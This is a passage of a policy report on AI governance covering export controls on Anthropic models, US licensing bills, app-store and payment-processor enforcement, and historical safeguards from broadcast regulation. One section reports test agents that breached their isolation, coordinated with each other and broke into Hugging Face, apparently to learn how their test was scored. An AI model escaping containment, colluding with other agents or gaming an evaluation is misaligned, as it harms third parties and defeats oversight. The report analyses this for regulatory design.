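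In June 2026 the same administration used export controls on AI models much more forcefully. It imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The models had been available for three days. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the government acted over a disputed jailbreak, a way of making a model ignore its restrictions, and that Anthropic thought the response disproportionate.

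Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for trusted cybersecurity defenders but kept Fable 5 restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). An agreement that month allowed the company to release both models, according to TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism*.

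The shutdown was quick because Anthropic had kept the weights. If it had published them, the same order would have achieved very little. As with General Electric's alternator in 1919, officials needed action from only one company. But Anthropic had no binding federal safety standard to test its models against before launch.

### Which rules are really licences?

Under a true licence, a developer must get government approval before releasing a model. Few current rules and proposals require this.

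| Measure | Main duty | Approval before release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
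| White House accord | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor | No | Voluntary, with a deadline of 31 December |
| China's filing system | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Yes in practice, for many public services | In force since August 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act | Undergo independent evaluation | No, but the government could block a dangerous model | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Undergo independent evaluation and get approval | Yes | Proposed |
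| SAFE AI Act | Meet government standards and undergo government testing | Nearly, since testing comes first and the government could block release | Discussion draft |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can promise very little, but California can fine a large developer that breaks the promises it makes. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) points out that officials still have to find out whether the developer kept its promises, and that the way California checks will affect rules elsewhere.

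The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to its first deadline, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could break its commitments without breaking the law, although few developers would want to antagonize the administration after what happened to Fable 5. Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would not be enough without binding federal standards (ARI, 2026).

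China's filing requirement for generative AI works like a licence. A company normally cannot launch a service for the Chinese public that could influence public opinion until the internet regulator accepts its filing. Official guidance from 2024 asks companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90 percent of a sample of answers are acceptable.

China's regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so licensing does not have to limit an industry to a few companies. However, many of the tests check for political content that the government forbids, and a company can pass them without showing that its model is safe in other ways. The system also exempts AI that companies develop or use without offering it to the Chinese public.

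The three American bills would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Only the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would create a full licence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law.

A licensing requirement and a power to block releases differ most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose it can examine ten models a year and developers finish thirty. The other twenty have to wait if each needs a licence, but can be released unexamined if the regulator can only block releases. Licensing is safer in that case, but it also lets officials punish a company by not processing its application.

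The FRONTIER Act has lost support from Republicans since July, when Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it with members of both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says that version would set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It sets no binding federal safety standards.

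In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Their draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models become more capable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures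 would take 18 months to start.

None of these bills had become law by 4 December. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

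A licence to release a model would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit may make developers more careful, but it came four months after the break-in.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that the systems AI companies use internally are among the least regulated, although they often include the most capable versions. Mehta proposes a system modelled on banking rules, in which riskier AI systems need stronger safeguards. One of its measures multiplies three quantities:

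risk = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* measures how independently the model can act, and *R* measures how many other systems and people it can affect, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model with *C* = 10²⁷ and *A* = 0.9 scores 9 × 10²³ if its developer isolates it well enough to keep *R* at 0.001. If the model gets out and *R* rises to 0.1, its score is 100 times higher. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of *R* for very capable models, so that isolation alone can never make one look harmless. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for that minimum. However, the score is only an estimate, and officials would depend on the developer for much of the information behind it. Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary trial, because no US agency has the authority to require such reports.

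Some of the laws and proposals cover internal use. California requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test a model before its developer uses it internally.

Even that would not have been enough in July, because the testing itself caused the harm. A government that requires more tests of dangerous abilities also needs rules for running them safely, like the containment rules for laboratories that study dangerous viruses. The rules could cover how a developer isolates the computers, who watches the agents and who can stop the test. The SAFE AI Act could be a start, because it would let the government require a specified level of human oversight.

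### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can also use its position as a customer to put pressure on a developer. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights.

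In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. President Trump also banned the company across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do business with it, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The order to contractors was potentially much more damaging than losing the Pentagon's own business, because many large companies do some work for the military.

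Anthropic sued in San Francisco, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures before her, ruling that they punished protected speech (CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). The government had argued that Anthropic could secretly change its models in ways that affected military operations. Lin found no evidence of a real threat and concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance". She noted that the government was still using Claude. According to TechSpot, the military had used it in the January raid in Venezuela and the war with Iran.

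A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

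Both orders can stand because the two courts considered different laws. The appeals court let the Pentagon bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, while Judge Lin blocked the much broader attempt to cut Anthropic off from the government and from contractors' other business. But the judges disagreed about why officials acted.

Katsas has a good point about reliability, because no army wants software that might refuse an order during an operation. That is a strong reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to use a law about the risk that somebody may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, when Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in the contract. The law also requires the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and declining to sign a new contract looks like such a measure. Lin's account is a much better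 fit for the attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, since a contractor's use of Claude in its civilian work could hardly disrupt a battle.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive, and Morse (2026) thinks it will probably agree to rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

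The designation led to cancelled, shortened or delayed contracts that TechSpot values at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Defense News reports that Anthropic claims billions in lost business. Anthropic kept its restrictions anyway. It had many other customers and could challenge the designation in court. The Pentagon had alternatives too, because OpenAI and other competitors were preparing to replace Claude in parts of the government.

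A licensing requirement could have given the government more leverage when the Pentagon was trying to make Anthropic remove restrictions that the company considered necessary for safety. If Anthropic had needed government approval for every new model, officials could have delayed the next one until the company gave in, without issuing a formal designation against it or making a decision that a judge could review.

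## Can app stores and other distributors enforce rules on AI?

Apple already treats iPhone apps much as the MONITOR Act would treat frontier models. It reviews each app before release and can reject it or remove it later. Google does the same in its Play store for Android phones. Nearly all smartphones run one of the two companies' operating systems, so governments have begun asking the companies to enforce rules on AI and other software.

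### What Apple and Google control

A developer must submit an app and its updates to the store for review. The store can remove the app in one country and keep offering it everywhere else. It also handles most payments inside apps and takes a commission of up to 30 percent. Since April 2025, however, a US court order has required Apple to let apps in the US link to other payment methods.

Removing an app from a store normally stops new downloads and updates but leaves installed copies working. Apple and Google have no similar control over a chatbot's website, which anyone can open in a browser, or over businesses whose software connects directly to a model. They can't stop people from running an open-weight model on their own computers either. Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store, but Google announced in 2025 that it would start requiring the developers of those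 apps to identify themselves.

Reviewing an app reveals little about the AI model behind it. A chatbot app is usually a small program that sends the user's question to the developer's data centre and displays the answer. The developer can replace the model in the data centre overnight without sending Apple or Google anything to review.

### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that could force TikTok out of the app stores. American officials feared that China could use the video app to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had until 19 January 2025 to sell its American business. If it didn't, app stores and internet hosting companies could no longer serve TikTok. Companies that broke this rule could be fined up to $5,000 for each user, according to WireScreen, a business research company. TikTok had about 170 million American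 users, so the maximum fine was about $850 billion.

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok divestiture law two days before the deadline for a sale, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if a sale was well under way, and no sale was.

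Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their stores for more than three weeks. They had good reason to be cautious, because a later president could have tried to collect the fines. AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, reports that Apple restored TikTok because the Attorney General had said the Justice Department would not enforce the law.

The Justice Department did much more than promise to delay enforcement. In its *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), a set of letters dated 5 April, Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple and Google that they had not violated the law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them. She reasoned that the law should not interfere with the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. This argument is weak, since Congress had passed the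 law to protect national security and the Supreme Court had just upheld it. Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters about the law, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business in January 2026, a year after the deadline. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit of 20 percent. RCA had the same limit on foreign shareholdings in 1919. Techdirt, a technology blog that had opposed the ban, points out that users kept the same app that officials had called a security danger.

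The law helped force a change of ownership, and the possible fine was so large that the stores at first obeyed it despite the president's order. But only the Attorney General could enforce the law, so the president could make it ineffective without asking Congress to repeal it.

### DeepSeek in South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek's chatbot app became popular worldwide in January 2025. South Korea's privacy regulator soon had doubts about how the Chinese company handled personal data, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February on the regulator's recommendation. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

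The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April. This was a good use of the control point because the regulator had a specific complaint under an existing privacy law, and DeepSeek could fix the problem.

In May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek either to stop sending Germans' data to China without the protection European law requires or to withdraw its app. When DeepSeek did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so a fine would have been hard to collect.

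Her report required the companies to examine the complaint promptly but did not require them to remove the app. They had to decide for themselves a difficult question of privacy law on which DeepSeek and a regulator disagreed.

DeepSeek had also published its model weights, so a German company could run the model on its own computers whatever the app stores decided. This bypass doesn't harm privacy, because the data never goes to China. But if officials had been worried that the model could help someone make a weapon, removing the app would have done almost nothing to prevent that.

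### ICEBlock and Eyes Up

ICEBlock let iPhone users report sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations. It had more than a million users when Apple removed it from the App Store in October 2025, according to MacRumors (2025), but people who had already downloaded it could still use it.

Bondi announced that she had contacted Apple on 2 October "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and that Apple had removed it. She and other officials said the app put officers in danger. They had some grounds for concern, because a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas the month before, and the FBI said he had searched for apps that tracked ICE agents. But no court had found ICEBlock illegal, and Bondi did not ask a court to rule on it.

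Joshua Aaron, who created ICEBlock, sued in December. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government argues that Apple had its own reasons for removing the app and that officials had only criticised it. Aaron replied that Bondi had publicly taken credit for the removal, and that officials' warnings of an investigation had made him give up plans for an Android version. The court had not ruled by mid-November 2026. Calvert (2026) expects the case to depend on what Bondi told Apple in private, because the law on informal pressure distinguishes persuasion from threats.

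A similar case went much better for the developer Mark Hodges, who made Eyes Up, an app that collects videos of ICE operations. The app does not show officers' current locations, so the safety argument against it was much weaker. Apple still removed it under a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" and rejected his appeal, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

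In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by hinting that Apple and Facebook could face prosecution. The Miami Herald reported that he called their statements "intimations of a threat". His order in May barred formal and informal pressure on Apple over Eyes Up. Judge AliKhan later refused to give ABC this kind of protection. On 12 November the government agreed to make Alonso's order permanent, according to *VICTORY*, a statement by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented Hodges.

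### Calls to remove X and Grok

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X dealt with the problem. They gave the companies until 23 January to reply.

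No law required the stores to act on this request, so the senators relied on the stores' own rules. Apple's rules ban content that is offensive "or just plain creepy", which these images clearly were. According to AppleInsider, the senators also pointed out that both companies had acted quickly against apps that tracked ICE.

Neither store removed X or Grok that month. X restricted image generation for users who did not pay, but MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) noted that paying users still had the tools. A few days later, X said it would stop all users from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes. The senators' letter may have helped, but by then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and British regulators were investigating X, so it is hard to give the senators much credit.

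The case for removing Grok was stronger than the one for removing ICEBlock, because some of the images were probably illegal and the victims had not agreed to them. The stores' different responses are easier to explain by power than by the strength of each case. Bondi ran the department that could prosecute Apple, whereas the three senators belonged to the minority party. X was also a much larger business than ICEBlock, and its owner, Elon Musk, could afford a long fight.

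### New duties in Texas and Europe

Texas has given app stores a much broader duty. Its law requires them to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, comparing it to making bookshops check the age of every customer at the door. An appeals court lifted the block in May 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Allows Texas To Enforce Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026).

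On 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene, so Texas can enforce its app age verification law while the lawsuit continues (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). Critics quoted in *Supreme Court Lets Texas Enforce Law* (Cortright, 2026) say the law "deputizes app stores to police" what minors may read and see.

The law could help parents keep young children away from chatbot apps, and a store can check a user's age once, which saves each developer from doing it. But a teenager who can't download a chatbot may be able to open its website. The law also covers apps that hardly anyone considers dangerous, such as weather apps. A rule for AI companions that applied to both apps and websites would target the harm more directly.

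The European Union's Digital Markets Act, by contrast, makes Apple allow other app stores on iPhones. In July 2026, Apple lost a court challenge to rules that force it to open its platforms (Dent, 2026, *Apple loses legal fight over its App Store 'gatekeeper' status in Europe*). More stores would make it harder for Apple to charge high commissions or exclude an app unfairly. They would also give regulators more companies to deal with, although Apple still checks iPhone apps from other stores for security.

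### Card companies and Civitai

Payment companies can pressure websites that app stores cannot reach. Civitai is an American site where people share models for making images, including small add-ons that imitate a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell found almost 35,000 such add-ons, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times.

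In May 2025 the card processor for Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, stopped serving it because of AI-generated sexual material. Civitai had already tightened its rules in April, and it now banned all models made to depict real people. It said that possible new payment partners required the ban, but it also mentioned new laws, and Trump had just signed one against sharing sexual images without consent. The processor probably did more to change Civitai's policies in a few weeks than years of complaints had, and it did so without a hearing or a public rule.

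But the models did not disappear. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of them on the much larger Hugging Face. A hosting site can ban the person who uploaded a file, but neither it nor the developer can recall downloaded copies. Payment companies have even less power over someone who gives models away, since there is no payment to stop.

Distributors can also remove far too much. In July 2025, the games site itch.io hid all its adult games from search after pressure from payment companies, because it had no time to check which ones broke the rules. This hid many lawful games along with the few that had caused the complaints.

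### App stores, card companies and hosting sites on the six tests

| Test | App stores | Card companies | Model-hosting sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most activity passes it | Phone apps only | Most consumer sales, but no free services | Many downloads of open-weight models |
| Few hands hold it | Yes | Yes | Fairly few |
| Violations are visible | In what the app does, but not in the model | Hardly at all | Sometimes, from a model's name or description |
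| Someone can refuse service | Yes, but installed copies usually keep working | Yes | Yes, but only for new downloads |
| The regulator has lawful authority | Yes, within limits on controlling speech | Yes, within the same limits | Depends on the country |
| The harm arises there | Sometimes, as with private data sent by an app | Rarely | Sometimes, as with a model of a real person |

App stores are the quickest way to stop a mass-market product from spreading. Apple removed the ICEBlock app on the day US Attorney General Pam Bondi asked, whereas the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave data centres abroad 90 days to get a licence. App stores can also warn millions of people with one notice on an app's page.

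App stores and other distributors are much less useful against the most serious risks from AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own computers, so there was no app for a store to remove. A criminal who pays for direct access to a model doesn't need an app either. Even for ordinary users, removal works better for some products than others. A chatbot works almost as well in a browser, but ICEBlock sent alerts to people within five miles of a sighting, which is much harder for a website to do.

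### Comparison with radio stations

The TikTok law used app stores much as the FCC used stations to control the networks in the dispute that led to *NBC v. United States*. Congress could not easily punish ByteDance in China, so it threatened Apple and Google instead. The FCC and Congress both made their demands in public, and the companies could challenge them in court.

However, the networks had no practical way to reach listeners except through stations, while most AI developers can reach users through their own websites. The FCC's rules also gave stations the freedom they wanted to choose their programmes. A store usually gains nothing from enforcing a government's rule except avoiding punishment, so it has little reason to find out whether the government is right.

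An app store is likely to remove too many apps, because it often loses less by removing an app than it risks by keeping it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an app earns a store $20,000 a year in commission, but keeping it carries a one in 1,000 chance of a government dispute that would cost the store $100 million. The expected loss from keeping the app is $100,000, which exceeds the commission, so the store removes it. The store has no financial reason to consider that the developer might lose $1 million in sales, or that users might lose something they rely on. ICEBlock was free, so Apple gave up no commission by removing it.

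A store also loses little if it makes the opposite mistake and keeps a harmful app available. When Apple and Google left Grok in their stores, the people in the images bore most of the harm. A large fine, like the one in the TikTok law, would make a store take such harm more seriously, but it would also make the store quicker to drop lawful apps.

Hodges had to sue the government because Apple had rejected his appeal, and the case took nine months. The final order stops officials from pressuring Apple, but it does not require Apple to take the app back. In mid-November Eyes Up was available on its own website and in Google's store, but still not in Apple's.

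## Which safeguards limited abuse and capture, and would they work for AI?

Mark Hodges won his case because the First Amendment limits how much officials can pressure a company such as Apple. Most other limits on control points came from ordinary laws and from how Congress designed its agencies. Eight of these safeguards recur in the history of American communications, and all have failed at times.

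### Clear statutory authority

When a law specifies what officials may do, judges can hold them to it. The US government sent four destroyers to stop the Miami cable landing, but the courts ruled that the president had no power to forbid it. Congress then passed the 1921 Act, which was a clear improvement on using warships because it named the grounds for refusing a licence and required a hearing.

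The Communications Act of 1934 predates the internet and so could not be clear about it, and the FCC interpreted the law differently each time the president changed. Jamison, in *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission*, describes how the FCC decided to regulate internet providers as common carriers under President Obama, largely reversed this under President Trump and reinstated it under President Biden.

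In June 2026, the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, but Americans lost access too. A law on dangerous models should specify who can order a shutdown, what danger justifies it and what evidence the official needs. Even then, officials might not enforce it. The TikTok law was very clear, but the Attorney General still gave up the government's claims under it.

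### Written standards and a ban on censorship

The FCC's network rules of 1941 listed the contract terms that could cost a station its licence, so a station could read the list and comply. The ban on censorship in the 1927 Act achieved much less, because the commissioners could still punish a station for failing to serve the "public interest" when its licence came up for renewal.

Another vague rule, the FCC's policy against distorting the news, dates from 1949 and has outlasted the fairness doctrine. Both parties have tried to use it against news they disliked. In 2018 Democratic senators asked the FCC to investigate Sinclair, a conservative station owner, under the policy, but the FCC did not act. In 2025 the FCC revived a complaint about how CBS had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. That July, Jamison reports, it also used the policy to make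 Paramount, which owned CBS, and Skydance commit to a diversity of viewpoints in the news before they could merge.

A narrow standard for AI would specify a danger and how to measure it. For example, it could forbid developers from releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The regulator could publish the method and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, so developers could not train their models on them. A requirement that AI be "safe and trustworthy" would be as open to interpretation as the "public interest" standard.

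A ban on censorship is harder to write for AI than for radio, because a ban that covered all text would also protect instructions for making a weapon. Congress could limit the regulator to a short list of dangerous kinds of output and forbid it to consider the political views in a model's output. China's filing system has no such limit and tests models for forbidden political content.

### Prompt court review

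Judge AliKhan blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licences 14 weeks after Disney sued, which is fast for a federal court. The NRA's case against Maria Vullo took seven years.

Fourteen weeks can be too long for AI. Suppose a new model has a six-month lead over its competitors. If an unlawful order keeps it off the market for 14 weeks, the developer loses more than half of that lead even if it wins in court.

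A television station can keep broadcasting while it appeals, but allowing the same for a model that might help someone make a weapon would be reckless. Congress could let the regulator stop such a model immediately, with the order expiring after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already put a similar limit on emergency orders that they issue without hearing the other side. The regulator would also need a deadline for decisions on new models, because it is hard for a company to appeal before it has received a decision.

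### WLBT and the public's right to object

Until 1966, viewers had no right to contest a television station's licence. That changed with a case about WLBT, an NBC station in Jackson, Mississippi. About 45 percent of the people in its main service area were black, but the station employed no black people, and its manager argued on the air against admitting a black student, James Meredith, to the state university. According to a 1955 complaint, WLBT showed a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble" when it cut off a network programme featuring a lawyer for the NAACP, the civil rights organisation.

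Everett Parker, a minister who ran the United Church of Christ's communication office, trained white residents of Jackson to monitor the programmes of the station WLBT (Mills 2004, *Changing Channels*). In April 1964 his office and two black leaders, Aaron Henry and R.L.T. Smith, asked the FCC not to renew the station's licence.

The FCC said viewers had no right to take part, because it allowed formal objections only from people who would lose money or whose signals would suffer interference. Even a company that competed with a station's owner only in selling appliances could object. The FCC found serious problems at WLBT but gave it a one-year licence without a hearing, hoping it would improve.

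In the D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), Judge Warren Burger ruled that the FCC had to hold a hearing and let viewers' representatives take part. He noted that the FCC could not monitor thousands of stations itself, and that rival stations might prefer a bad competitor to a good one. The FCC feared too many objectors, but Burger replied that it could limit participation to responsible local groups, such as churches and unions, and that the cost would keep numbers down. Numbers did stay low, as no other group joined the case.

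The hearing took place in Jackson in May 1967. The examiner made the challengers prove their accusations, although the station was supposed to show that it deserved a licence. He called their week of monitoring "worthless". The FCC renewed the licence again in 1968, by five votes to two.

The challengers went back to court. In the D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969), Burger cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants, because the agency's handling of the case was "beyond repair". Two of the judges later complained of "scandalous delay" and doubted that Congress had meant to let a station keep its licence indefinitely because the FCC could not hold a proper hearing.

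Even then, the owner, Lamar Life, went on running the station for a time. In February 1970 the FCC refused to impound Lamar's profits from this period, as the D.C. Circuit's *Civic Communications Corporation* describes. A group with a biracial board became the temporary operator in 1971, according to the Historical Marker Database's *WLBT-TV*. It hired a black station manager, William Dilday, and the station won a Peabody award for exposing a state legislator's conflicts of interest. Five groups competed for the permanent licence, one of which could continue only because a Texas banker paid its costs. A merged group with majority black ownership received the licence in December 1979, more than fifteen years after the petition, and Henry became its chairman.

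The right to object worked in Jackson, and Mills credits it with making stations elsewhere hire more black staff. But it needed determined people, two court victories and a lot of money. Burger was also too optimistic about cost as a filter, because cost deters a small church much more than a political party. The Democrats' campaign against right-wing radio shows how a well-funded group can use complaints to harass stations.

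The right has since weakened. Mills says deregulation left the public fewer opportunities to take part. *What is Left of Listener Standing?* argues that viewers' right to sue cannot survive a 1992 Supreme Court decision that tightened the rules on who may bring a case. Congress could still let people take part in agency hearings, even if they could not sue afterwards.

For AI, Burger's reasoning supports letting the public object when a developer renews its licence rather than before each new model. By then the public has seen how the company behaves, and a hearing need not delay a release. But outsiders cannot see how a developer uses its models internally, whereas WLBT's viewers could record everything the station broadcast. A right to object would therefore be of little use without access to incident reports and test results. The right should also cover people who don't use the product,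 such as customers of a bank that an AI agent has broken into.

### Equal treatment and separation

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose applying the law of railways, telephones and other utilities to AI. They think the industry's four layers are stable enough to regulate now, and that waiting would give the largest companies time to entrench themselves.

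One of Narechania and Sitaraman's proposals is a duty to treat customers equally. Cloud providers would have to accept all customers, with limited exceptions, and publish uniform prices. Chip companies would have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce, and model developers would have to give app makers equal access. They also want customers to be able to switch cloud providers more easily, as telephone customers can keep their numbers when they change carriers.

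Equal-treatment duties worked well when the rule was simple, as with telephone numbers, but badly when the dominant company could invent new conditions, as AT&T did when it made customers lease a protective unit for other companies' devices. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that such duties are hard to police, partly because a business may be afraid to report a company it depends on.

Equal prices may not produce equal costs. Training a model with 10²⁷ calculations takes about 700 million chip-hours. If a cloud provider raises its price for everyone from the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier to $3, an independent developer pays about $700 million more. The provider's own developer also pays that much more on paper, but the money stays within the company.

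Narechania and Sitaraman therefore prefer separation, which would bar cloud companies from developing models or selling AI applications. A regulator can easily see whether a company is in a forbidden business. If combining chips and cloud services turns out to be useful, they would allow that but keep both separate from models and applications.

The break-up of the Bell System is the best evidence for separation, because its local companies soon bought much less of their equipment from their former sister company. The Hepburn Act of 1906, which Narechania and Sitaraman cite as a model, is less encouraging. It was meant to stop railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, but in 1909 the Supreme Court allowed a railway to carry coal owned by a separate company, even if the railway held shares in that company. A similar loophole for AI would leave in place Microsoft's stake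 in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic.

Separating cloud companies from AI developers would help with safety as well as competition, because a separate cloud company would have less reason to overlook a developer's violations. The main drawback is that AI developers would lose some of their richest investors. Equal treatment is harder to reconcile with safety, since a provider that must accept everyone cannot drop a customer simply because it distrusts them. The law would have to let providers refuse customers for specific safety reasons and let those customers appeal.

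### Independent commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress set up the FCC with members from both parties and fixed terms so that it would be harder for a president to control. This sometimes helped. In 2020 Trump wanted the FCC to narrow the legal protection of social media companies that remove users' posts. Michael O'Rielly, a Republican commissioner, publicly doubted that the FCC had the authority to do this, and it had not acted when Trump left office. But Trump had withdrawn O'Rielly's nomination for another term.

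By Jamison's account, the FCC failed to act independently of the president in 2014. Its chairman, Tom Wheeler, was preparing moderate rules for internet providers when President Obama publicly asked for the "strongest possible rules". Wheeler quickly adopted Obama's position.

The law creating the FCC has no rule on when a president may fire a commissioner. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had stronger protection, because a president could fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats without accusing them of any of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

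Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. In his view, the Constitution gives that power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it. Voters then know whom to blame, but the president can also immediately fire an official who refuses to punish the president's critics.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. The same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire, stay in office while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court relied on the central bank's long history, which a new AI agency would not have.

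If an AI regulator could license or fine developers, the president could almost certainly fire its leaders at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other ways for Congress to limit a president's influence. The Senate can reject nominees, and Congress can narrow an agency's powers or require a quorum or supermajority for its decisions.

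Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to block a model. The president's party would then need at least one opposition vote to block one. But the president could fire the two opposition members, leaving three who cannot block anything. The rule would still protect developers from a vindictive president, but a president who wanted no regulation could disable the commission this way and leave the public unprotected.

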